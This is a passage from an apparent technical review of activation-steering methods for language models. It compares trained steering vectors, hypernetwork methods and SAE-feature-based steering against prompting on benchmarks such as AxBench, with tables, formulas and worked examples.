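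An earlier method, BiPO, also compares pairs in both directions, but it measures each reply's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this limits steering, because an unsteered model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to a programming question. RePS drops the comparison with the unsteered model, hence "reference-free" in its name. BiPO's single vectors scored only 0.173 to 0.217 on Gemma 2.

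The table gives overall scores for prompting and for three kinds of intervention, each trained with the ordinary language-modelling loss and with RePS. The 12B and 27B models are from the newer Gemma 3 family.

| Intervention | Loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
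| Single vector | Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Single vector | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | Language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | Language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

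For single vectors, RePS raises the score by 0.04 to 0.10 on Gemma 2 and by less on Gemma 3, where the 0.011 gain on the 12B model could easily be due to chance. These gains are much smaller than the improvement from 0.024 to 0.788 in the previous table, so getting the strength right in training mattered far more than the choice of loss.

The weight $\beta^+$ may explain why the two losses give similar results. Suppose the unsteered model gives an ordinary reply a log-probability of −40 and a reply about bridges −100, so that $\beta^+ = 60$. Raising the bridge reply's average log-probability per token by 0.1 then increases $\Delta^+$ by 6, while lowering the ordinary reply's by 0.1 increases it by only 0.1. Training on $\Delta^+$ therefore mainly makes the bridge reply more likely, as ordinary language modelling does. Consistent with this, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that the two losses produced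 vectors pointing in similar directions, though the vectors trained with the language-modelling loss were better at detecting concepts.

On the 2B model, RePS sometimes beat prompting. On the 9B, 12B and 27B models, its best single vector scored 82% to 83% as high as prompting. However, Wu, Yu and colleagues gave the larger models an easier test, with 100 concepts and replies of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. They chose the longer limit because prompting scored best at that length. LoRA and LoReFT scored well below the single vector on these models, but both were harder to tune there, so better scores may be possible.

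Wu, Yu and colleagues also changed the training instructions for Gemma 3. AxBench trains on mathematics problems for mathematical concepts and on programming tasks for code concepts, but it tests every concept on general requests from Alpaca-Eval. This mismatch may have lowered the scores of trained methods in the original benchmark, but it doesn't affect prompting, which uses no training data.

Subtracting the same vectors can suppress a concept, though in ordinary use a prompt telling the model to avoid the concept worked better. RePS and the language-modelling loss did about equally well on Gemma 2, and RePS did better on Gemma 3. When users tried to persuade the model to ignore its instructions, prompting became much less reliable, and the vectors generally worked better, at least at the better of the layers tested. A user's message can't turn off the change that steering makes to the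 activations.

### Generating the intervention from a description

ReFT-r1 and RePS train a new vector for each concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one network on about 16,000 concepts to produce a vector from a concept's description. The network is a copy of the steered model with some of the later layers removed. It also takes the steered model's activations on the user's instruction as input, so the same concept gets a different vector for each instruction.

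HyperSteer scored much higher when it read the instruction as well as the description. On concepts from its training data, the full version scored 0.742 on the 2B model, while a version that read only the description scored 0.512, almost the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509. Adjusting only the strength seems to help much less. Wu, Yu and colleagues found no significant gain from learning a separate strength for each token.

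Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, went further with a method called FLAS, which moves each activation in several small steps. At each step, a network $v$ looks at the current activation $h_k$, the concept's description $c$ and the progress so far, and decides where to go next:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\!\left(h_k, \frac{kT}{N}, c\right).$$

$N$ is the number of steps, normally 3, and $T$ sets the overall strength. In FLAS the direction that $v$ gives can change between steps and between tokens. If it were always the same, this would be ordinary steering with a fixed vector. Training uses only replies that contain the concept, with random values of $T$ and a penalty that keeps different concepts from producing the same movement.

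The table compares these methods at layer 20. HyperSteer and FLAS were trained on the "known" concepts but not on the "new" ones. The test instructions for the known concepts were not in the training data.

| Method | 2B, known | 2B, new | 9B, known | 9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
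| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer roughly matches prompting on known concepts but scores lower on new ones. FLAS has the highest published scores among these methods and beats prompting in all four columns while using the same steering strength for every concept. Its lead on new concepts is large for the 2B model but only 0.022 for the 9B model. Jin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.968 to 1.060 for FLAS's score of 1.015 on the 2B model. If the uncertainty is similar for the 9B model, FLAS and prompting are about equal on new concepts there.

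Both methods depend on a broad set of training concepts. HyperSteer's score on new concepts rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training concepts doubled. On the 2B model, FLAS overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. It also has 97.6 million trainable parameters on that model, compared with a few thousand in a steering vector. With one step instead of three, its score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.837, still above prompting but by a much smaller margin.

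### Whether trained steering matches prompting

Bao and colleagues' method, PrOSV, got closer to prompting with a plain vector by adding it only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and not to the reply. With a preference loss, PrOSV scored 0.803 at layer 10 of the 2B model, above prompting's 0.698, and 0.905 at layer 20 of the 9B model, below prompting's 1.075. On 100 concepts with Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from another family, it scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting.

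Bao and colleagues also tested the steered models on school mathematics problems from a small version of GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of problems the models answered correctly while each method steered them towards an AxBench concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
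| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

Steering at every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, even though a vector trained this way scored 0.886 on AxBench's concepts for the 9B model. The instruct score doesn't reflect this damage because it measures only relevance. PrOSV did far less damage, but more than prompting. On the two Gemma models, it also lost much of its steering effect on these prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long. Its overall steering score on them was 0.58 for the 9B model, compared with 1.33 for prompting. On Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV scored 1.08, about the same as on AxBench's shorter instructions, but prompting scored 1.47.

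Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including ReFT-r1, RePS, HyperSteer and FLAS, on both Gemma 2 models. Every activation-steering method that introduced more of the concept than prompting also caused more side effects overall. For example, a method by Heyman and Vandeputte that varies the strength by token and acts at every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the 9B model, but lost an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale of side effects. The comparison with prompting depends partly on how Yang and colleagues combine very different side effects into one number, and a user who cares only about the concept might accept that loss. Methods that learn their intervention from examples generally offered a better trade-off than methods that don't, such as DiffMean and SAE features.

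## What a dictionary trained for reconstruction may lack

Better feature selection, labels and steering strengths can help only if the dictionary contains a direction that steers well towards the concept. SAE training doesn't ensure this, because the loss depends only on how accurately and sparsely the SAE reconstructs activations. This may be a basic limit on feature steering, although some of the shortfall could come from training choices that researchers can change.

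### A direction that reconstructs well and steers badly

Suppose the activation in a two-number stream is $(0, 0)$ on ordinary text and $(6, 1)$ on text about bridges. Suppose also that the first number has no effect on the later layers, while a higher second number makes the model more likely to write about bridges. The table compares three directions of length 1 that a single feature could have.

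| Direction | Share of the squared length it can rebuild | Rise in the second number at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 97% | 0 |
| $(0.99, 0.16)$ | 100% | 0.8 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 3% | 5 |

The first direction reconstructs the activation almost perfectly, missing only 1 of the squared length of $6^2 + 1^2 = 37$, but it has no effect on the output. The third is ideal for steering but nearly useless for reconstruction. SAE training would find the second, which needs a strength of about 30 to have the same effect on the output as the third at a strength of 5. Nearly all of that strength would go into the first number, and in a real model such a large vector would mask much of the original activation.

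Training a direction on example replies, as ReFT-r1 does, would move it towards $(0, 1)$, because only the second number makes those replies more likely. DiffMean would subtract $(0, 0)$ from $(6, 1)$ and get the same direction as the SAE's. The training goal could therefore explain why SAE features and DiffMean both score far below ReFT-r1 on AxBench, but not why DiffMean scores slightly above SAE features.

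Real dictionaries contain many features with little influence on the output. When Wang and colleagues amplified features one at a time, the changes in confidence clustered around zero in all three models. But some of the thousands of directions in a dictionary steer well, even though the dictionary was not trained for steering. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen matched to forum tags reached overall scores of about 0.6 on several forums.

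A different loss might produce more such features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, point to an earlier proposal to train SAEs end to end, by comparing the model's output on the reconstruction with its output on the original activation. In the example, this loss would not penalize errors in the first number and would favor $(0, 1)$. It still wouldn't reward a feature for steering well on unrelated text. Jedryszek and Crook leave combining end-to-end training with their own method to later work.

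### Concepts without a feature of their own

A dictionary can also lack a feature for the concept altogether, especially if the concept is rare in the training text.

A dictionary trained for reconstruction may also merge concepts that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two such concepts without labels or further assumptions. Suppose every training text about bridges is also about fog, and the two concepts add $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ to the activation. Two separate features rebuild the sum exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7 if $\lambda = 1$. One feature along $(0.6, 0.8)$ also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5. Training would therefore merge the concepts, and steering towards bridges would also bring in fog. DiffMean would have the same problem with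 these texts, but someone collecting labelled examples can include texts about bridges in sunshine.

SAEs don't reliably learn features even for common patterns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors gave the same match, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

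Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its counterpart in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. Someone who wanted to steer towards the first pattern might therefore find a feature for it in only one of the SAEs. The share of unmatched features falls only slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

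SAEs trained with the older penalty on feature strength agreed more across seeds than top-k SAEs did, and larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every Gemma Scope SAE from the same seed, so results from that collection, including AxBench's, can't show how much steering scores vary with the seed.

More training data also changes which features an SAE learns, even when reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.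 Very different dictionaries can evidently reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

Missing features may matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. With a looser test that compared only decoder directions, the average was about 75%. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group almost never did.

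They then measured the harm from removing features from the reconstruction. Because unstable features were active less often, they removed four for every stable one, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. Labels for unstable features were also more likely to describe fragments of words (38.9% mentioned a "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features). As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, which suggests that the SAEs capture similar information but divide it among features differently.

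This is a good reply to the worry that each SAE misses most of what the model represents, but a weaker reply to doubts about steering. Removing a feature for a rare topic has almost no effect on ordinary text, even if adding it would steer the model very well. An SAE may also cover the right part of the space but divide it so that no single feature corresponds to the concept the user wants.

However, Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts from the features' labels, so gaps in coverage can't explain the low scores on that benchmark except where a label was wrong.

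### Vectors that need several features

A good steering direction might also be a mixture of features that no single feature provides. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) passed mean-difference vectors through an SAE's encoder to see which features the vectors contained. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it. They built it from 340 prompt pairs at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and decomposed it with a Gemma Scope SAE.

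The encoder produced almost the same output for the corrigibility vector as for a vector of zeros. The most active feature had a strength of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and the second most active had 36.34 and 35.94. The steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's biases, which don't depend on the input, largely determined the output.

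Making the vector longer didn't solve the problem. Activations share a component regardless of the text, and the encoder's biases compensate for it. For the most active feature, this component is strongly negative and the bias is 86.20, so the two roughly cancel on normal text. Subtraction removes the component from a mean-difference vector, so nothing cancels the bias.

The encoder also can't give a feature a negative strength. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behavior, so the vector should reduce them. The encoder sets such a feature to zero, and can activate a different one in its place. For example, one feature was active mainly on the non-corrigible prompts, and its direction was nearly opposite to that of a second feature (cosine similarity −0.82). When the vector pointed away from the first feature, the encoder therefore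 activated the second, which was rarely active on either set of prompts.

These problems arise from using the encoder to interpret a steering vector, which AxBench's SAE steering doesn't do. It adds a decoder direction to the activation. Steering can also subtract a direction, as Anthropic did when it turned features down, so the restriction to non-negative strengths doesn't apply to it.

A mean-difference vector can raise some features and lower many others at once, while a single feature can't. This difference probably matters more for corrigibility, where the two sets of prompts show opposite behavior, than for making an ordinary reply mention bridges. The limit applies to single features rather than to the whole dictionary. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths, which would allow negative values and keep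 the encoder's inputs normal. They had not yet tested this.

### Sparsity and weight penalties

If a change in training made features steer better, at least part of the shortfall would not be inherent to SAEs. Sparsity is an obvious property to change. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that AxBench used SAEs with many active features per token because those were the ones with published labels. They took their relabelled features from much sparser SAEs, with about 10 or 11 active features per token.

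Wang and colleagues' study has been cited for the idea that sparsity matters, but its result is narrower. It measured how well an SAE's interpretability predicts its steering score at different levels of sparsity. The rank correlation was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 with 160 and −0.05 with 820. Interpretability was therefore a better guide to steering among sparser SAEs, but this doesn't show that sparser SAEs steered better. Each correlation rests on only 15 SAEs, and just the first was statistically significant.

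When Jørgensen and Hansen repeated their test with less sparse SAEs, the steering scores changed little. This is compatible with the earlier study's result, although they present the two as contrasting. The earlier study compares whole SAEs, while theirs covers only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Those matches could be good in both kinds of SAE even if the remaining features differed. The repeat test still makes it less likely that sparsity explains why the relabelled features scored so much higher than AxBench's.

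Changing the SAE design doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs across five designs and six levels of sparsity, yet before selection, the average score for each model was about as low as AxBench's. A few of the SAEs could be much better than average, but the averages give no sign that the usual design choices bring a large general improvement.

More training data seems unlikely to help much. Ghosh and colleagues ran several tests that edit or remove features, such as changing one attribute of an entity while leaving its other attributes alone. The scores didn't rise consistently with the amount of data. The choice of training activations had a clearer effect, and SAEs trained on a random sample generally scored better than those trained on a sample chosen for variety. None of the tests measured whether a feature could add a concept to a reply.

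Jedryszek and Crook tried a small change to the loss. They added a penalty on the size of the SAE's own weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\right).$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ contain all the encoder and decoder vectors, and $\lambda_w$ sets the size of the penalty. The experiments used top-k SAEs, which need no separate sparsity penalty. Every decoder direction had a fixed length of 1, so in practice the new penalty could shrink only the encoder.

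On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the share of usable features that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The steering test used 300 usable features sampled from each SAE, each applied to three prompts at the same strength. A judge model compared the steered and unsteered text, and steering counted as successful if it brought the text closer to the feature's label. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

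Part of this increase comes from testing only the features that received a valid label. All 300 features from the ordinary SAE received one, but only 185 of the 300 from the SAE with the weight penalty did. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 replies (6.3%) with the ordinary SAE and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with the other. If the 115 unlabelled features counted as failures, the second rate would be 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance. For a user who picks only labelled features, 13.0% is the relevant figure.

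The penalty also left only 1,699 of 16,384 features usable. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. A smaller dictionary may steer more reliably because it has fewer redundant features, but it probably covers fewer concepts. Jedryszek and Crook's judge didn't rate fluency or relevance to an instruction, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty would raise an AxBench score.

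The earlier experiments on swapping names are better evidence that training matters, because newer SAE designs nearly matched supervised directions in them. But those dictionaries specialized in one type of sentence. For general dictionaries, choosing and labelling features differently has so far raised scores much more than training the dictionaries differently.

### How to measure the limit

The most direct test would be to steer with every feature in the dictionary and record the best score for each concept. Existing selection methods use signals that take less compute, such as how well a feature detects the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen called it infeasible to evaluate every combination of feature and label.

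The same steered replies could be used to test all 500 concepts, because a reply depends on the feature, the strength and the instruction, but not on the concept under test. With 16,384 features, six strengths and ten instructions, the model would generate about 983,000 replies. Wang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on two GPUs to evaluate 100 features of Gemma-2-2B this way, so the whole dictionary would take just over 100 days on the same hardware.

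Rating the replies would be the larger expense. A judge would have to check each one for 500 concepts, for a total of about 490 million ratings. Wang and colleagues paid about $5 for what should have been 18,000 ratings, and at that price the total would be roughly $140,000. The judge could skip replies that had already received a 0 for relevance or fluency, since their overall score would be 0 whatever the concept rating. A simple word search could rule out many more.

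The researchers would then have to retest the leading candidates on new instructions, because some would have scored well by luck. If the best features still scored far below ReFT-r1 on the same concepts, better selection and labelling could not close the gap for that dictionary. To blame training without labels in general, the researchers would need the same result from SAEs with other seeds, sizes and losses. If the best features came close to ReFT-r1, the dictionary would already contain good steering directions, and the remaining problem would be finding them without such a search.

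## Combining SAE features with supervised directions

Steering with every feature in a dictionary would show which ones work, but it would take a lot of compute. Several methods instead use labelled texts to choose, weight or correct SAE features, which takes less. The resulting vectors usually steer better than a single feature picked by its label. The labelled texts alone could explain this, since a mean-difference vector also scores above a single feature on AxBench without using a dictionary. A fair test has to include a dense vector (one computed directly from the activations) that uses the same labelled texts and is tuned equally carefully.

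### Features as targets

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use an SAE feature to specify what the text should contain, then look for a steering direction that produces it. To measure the effects of steering, they first steered the base version of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, ran the resulting text back through the model, and recorded how much each SAE feature's average activation changed. Steering with a feature that is active on month names after a day, as in "1st of January", mainly increased the activation of features for the digits of years.

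They measured these effects for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b .$$

Here $x$ is a steering vector of length 1, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted change in each of 16,384 features, and $b$ is the change that occurs whatever the vector. To steer towards feature $j$, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS) takes the $j$-th column of $M$ and subtracts a correction for $b$:

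$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|} .$$

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and $M$ has two columns, $(3, 4)$ for a bridge feature and $(1, 0)$ for a common feature that rises under any steering. Let $b = (0, 2)$. The first term of $s$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Since $Mb = (2, 0)$, the second term is $(1, 0)$, and $s$ points along $(-0.4, 0.8)$. Adding $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the stream would raise the bridge feature by 5 and the common feature by 2.6. Adding $(-1, 2)$, which lies along $s$, would also raise the bridge feature by 5 but the common feature by only 1, even though this vector is more than twice as long.

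A more obvious approach is to solve for the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising feature $j$ and nothing else. This scored 0.120 on average, compared with 0.360 for SAE-TS. Chalnev and colleagues think this is because of how they collected the data. They set each vector's strength so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. A direction that disturbs many features reaches this limit at a low strength, so its recorded effects are small. The column $M_j$ therefore already favors directions with few side effects.

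Their test covered nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. The model continued the words "I think" for 32 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for the topic and for coherence. Each topic's score is the product of the two ratings, each rescaled from 0 to 1, at the best steering strength for that topic. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with their own method, FGAA, in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. The table gives both sets of averages.

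| Method | 2B, first study | 9B, first study | 2B, second study | 9B, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | – | – | 0.470 | 0.398 |

SAE-TS and the decoder direction target the same feature, and neither uses labelled texts about the topic. The rise from 0.129 to 0.360 therefore comes from measuring how steering vectors change the text, which is information that SAE training never uses.

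The fault in the decoder directions also seems partly systematic. Chalnev and colleagues fitted a single rotation that turns decoder directions towards the columns of $M$, and applied it together with the same correction for $b$. The resulting vectors averaged 0.312 on the 2B model. One rotation could hardly improve so many decoder directions if each were wrong in its own way. Some of the gain may instead come from the correction. Steering with the correction alone raised the coherence rating from 0.64 to 0.72, and at a higher strength it put proper nouns into almost every text, so the judge may prefer texts with names in them.

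SAE-TS's lead over the mean-difference vector is less secure. It depends partly on one topic, London, where SAE-TS scored 0.538 on the 2B model and the mean-difference vector scored 0.048. Without London, the average lead falls from 0.144 to 0.100 on the 2B model and from 0.085 to 0.064 on the 9B model. On the 9B model, the mean-difference vector scored higher than SAE-TS on four of the nine topics and roughly tied it on another.

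### Setting the target from labelled texts

SAE-TS needs someone to pick the target feature, and its dictionary for the 9B model had no feature specifically for London, so the researchers combined three related ones. FGAA chooses the target from labelled texts. Soo and colleagues encode texts with and without the behavior and subtract the average feature activations:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{with}) - \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{without}) .$$

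They discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, and those that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. From the rest they keep the few with the largest positive differences, between one and eight depending on the topic. These differences form a target $t$, which takes the place of feature $j$ in the SAE-TS formula:

$$s = \frac{Mt}{\|Mt\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|} .$$

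If $t$ contains only one feature, this method is the same as SAE-TS. Soo and colleagues also tried including features with large negative differences, but this often made steering worse. The positive features for praise mostly concerned encouragement and admiration, while the negative ones ranged from crime to sarcasm and fatigue. Pushing down all the negative features may suppress language the model needs.

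FGAA scored best on eight of nine topics on the 2B model but on only four on the 9B model, where the mean-difference vector scored best on three. Part of FGAA's advantage may come from tuning, because Soo and colleagues chose the number of features separately for each topic by steering with every option and rating the results. The mean-difference vector has no such setting. It was probably also a weak baseline, because the published examples for two of the topics contain only ten short sentences on each side, such as "You're my everything" and "I don't care", far fewer than AxBench supplies.

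FGAA and the mean-difference vector both use labelled texts, but FGAA also uses the map $M$, which draws on 50,000 steering experiments. A fairer comparison would use a mean-difference vector corrected with the same map, for example by subtracting the term for $b$. Neither study tested such a vector or included prompting.

Soo and colleagues also measured side effects on the 2B model. With all four methods, scores on MMLU and a harder version of it stayed near normal at strengths below 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150. FGAA steered that model towards love best at a strength of 80, so choosing the strength by steering score can reduce the model's general ability.

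### Features as a filter

A dictionary can also clean up a dense vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start from the observation that varied training texts leave irrelevant content in mean-difference and probe vectors. They encode the labelled texts with an SAE, amplify the features that best separate the two sets, and compute the vector from the reconstructions. Because the decoder is linear and its bias cancels in the subtraction, the mean-difference version amounts to

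$$w = \sum_i g_i\, \Delta_i\, d_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the factor applied to feature $i$. A factor above 1 strengthens the feature and a factor of 0 removes it.

Zhao and colleagues report that this raised steering success by 4% to 16%. Both versions of each vector come from the same labelled texts, which helps separate the effect of the features from the effect of the labels. If each version was also applied at a suitable strength, the gain must come from the SAE dictionary.

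Mayne and colleagues cite some earlier evidence for the idea, an experiment on GPT-2 XL in which removing apparently irrelevant features from a steering vector sometimes improved it. Zhao and colleagues also avoid the distortions caused by encoding a steering vector directly, because they encode ordinary activations.

The filter can remove content that varies at random between the texts, but not content that always accompanies the concept. For example, if the texts about bridges are travel writing and the other texts are not, it amplifies a travel feature along with the bridge feature. A person could read the feature labels and delete the travel feature by hand, which would not be possible with a dense vector because it has no labeled features.

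### Weighting many features

Other methods build the whole vector from selected features. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) steers a model towards a particular language. It encodes matching sentences in the target language and in reference languages, takes the features with the largest differences in either direction, and weights each by its signed difference. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) instead selects features by correlation and steers with them during generation.

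The statistic used to select features makes a large difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares four options: the difference in a feature's average activation between the two sets of texts, the difference in how often it activates, both differences together, and how much information the feature carries about the model's behavior. It then adds a step called NIFS, which replaces some of the selected features with others whose decoder directions are similar to those of the top-ranked features, and weights each added feature according to that similarity.

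The study includes a mean-difference vector and a probe computed from the same labelled activations, so it is one of the few that directly compare SAE features with dense vectors. The table shows success rates in percent on three tasks: knowledge conflicts (where the prompt contradicts what the model has memorized), changing sentiment, and removing toxic language. The last two columns give the lowest and highest results among the four rules.

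| Model and task | Unsteered | Mean-difference vector | Probe | SAE features | With NIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 | 68.6–71.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 | 47.3–66.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 | 74.5–85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 | 59.5–60.1 |
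| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 | 46.4–50.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 | 73.3–75.5 |

With the same labels, selected SAE features beat the mean-difference vector in five of the six rows, regardless of the selection rule. The exception is knowledge conflicts on Gemma, where the mean-difference vector slightly outperformed even NIFS. Overall, these results are the best evidence here that an SAE dictionary can improve on using labelled data alone.

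However, the size of the advantage is uncertain. It is large on Llama but only a few points on Gemma. On Llama's sentiment task, the four rules differ by up to 20 points, so choosing the wrong one would gain almost nothing over the dense vector. Some of the gain may also reflect stronger steering. On that task, selecting by average activation raised success from 45.0% to 59.7% but lowered an automatic measure of fluency from 4.37 to 3.98. The information-based rule did better on both measures, with 65.6% success and a fluency of 4.26.

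NIFS improved all four rules on every task for these two models, usually by one or two points and at most by 4.5. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, it improved 11 of 12 results by up to 2.8 points, but that test did not include a dense vector for comparison. The similarity between features seems to matter, since in a further test on toxicity, random features from the same pool did 2 to 6 points worse than the similar ones.

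These vectors are much harder to inspect than a single feature. The study tried between 100 and 1,500 features per vector, and success levelled off or fell as the number grew. For removing toxicity from Gemma's output, the feature with the largest difference had a label about creativity in arts and design, and the third-ranked feature's label was about medical test results. Researchers can evidently use labelled texts to build a useful vector from features that nobody would have picked by name.

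Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses features by their predicted effect on a whole distribution. The method, DESSIRT, records how often each feature is active in texts of the desired type ($p_A$) and in the texts it starts from ($p_B$). The gap for one feature is

$$j = H\!\left(\tfrac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_A) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_B),$$

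where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. A feature that is active 40% of the time in one set and 10% in the other contributes 0.09 bits, while 12% and 10% contribute less than 0.001. DESSIRT uses the SAE's own weights to estimate how adding a vector would change these frequencies. It then adds features one at a time, each time taking the one that most reduces the total gap, and skips any that would move the model too far from general text.

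In the main test, the model wrote one question about a given topic while being steered toward a particular kind of question, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. A judge model sorted the questions into seven kinds. On Gemma-2-9B-it, DESSIRT at layer 31 produced the intended kind 95% of the time on average, compared with 88% for a version of Zhao and colleagues' method at the same layer and 82% for prompting.

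Most of prompting's deficit comes from one of the seven kinds of question, those about scope, where it succeeded only 25.5% of the time. On the other six, it averaged 91%, compared with 95% for DESSIRT. For each kind of question, the steering score is also the best of up to 34 combinations of strength and another setting, while prompting has a single score. The result shows that feature steering can compete with prompting on a narrow task with plentiful labels (at least 10,000 generated examples for each kind of question), but the main comparison doesn't include a dense vector, so we can't tell what the features contributed.

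### Optimizing within the dictionary

SAE-SSV, a 2025 method by He, Jin and colleagues, uses labelled data both to select features and to train a steering vector. It ranks features by an F-statistic, which compares the difference between two sets of texts with the variation within each set, and then trains the vector within the space that the selected features span.

This restriction can't improve the fit to the training examples, because a dense vector can equal any vector in that space. It can help only in other ways, such as by reducing overfitting to a small dataset or avoiding directions that damage the text. The right baseline is therefore a dense vector trained on the same examples, as in ReFT-r1 or RePS.

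Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, come close to such a test. They edit the queries of attention heads, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, and train a small SAE for each head. For each class of output, they average the SAE features over labelled examples to get a center $c_k$. When steering, they start from the features $z$ of the model's first answer and repeatedly adjust them to increase

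$$P(T \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\|z - c_T\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|z - c_k\|^2}},$$

where $T$ is the target class. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability simplifies to

$$2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P(k \mid z)\, c_k\Big).$$

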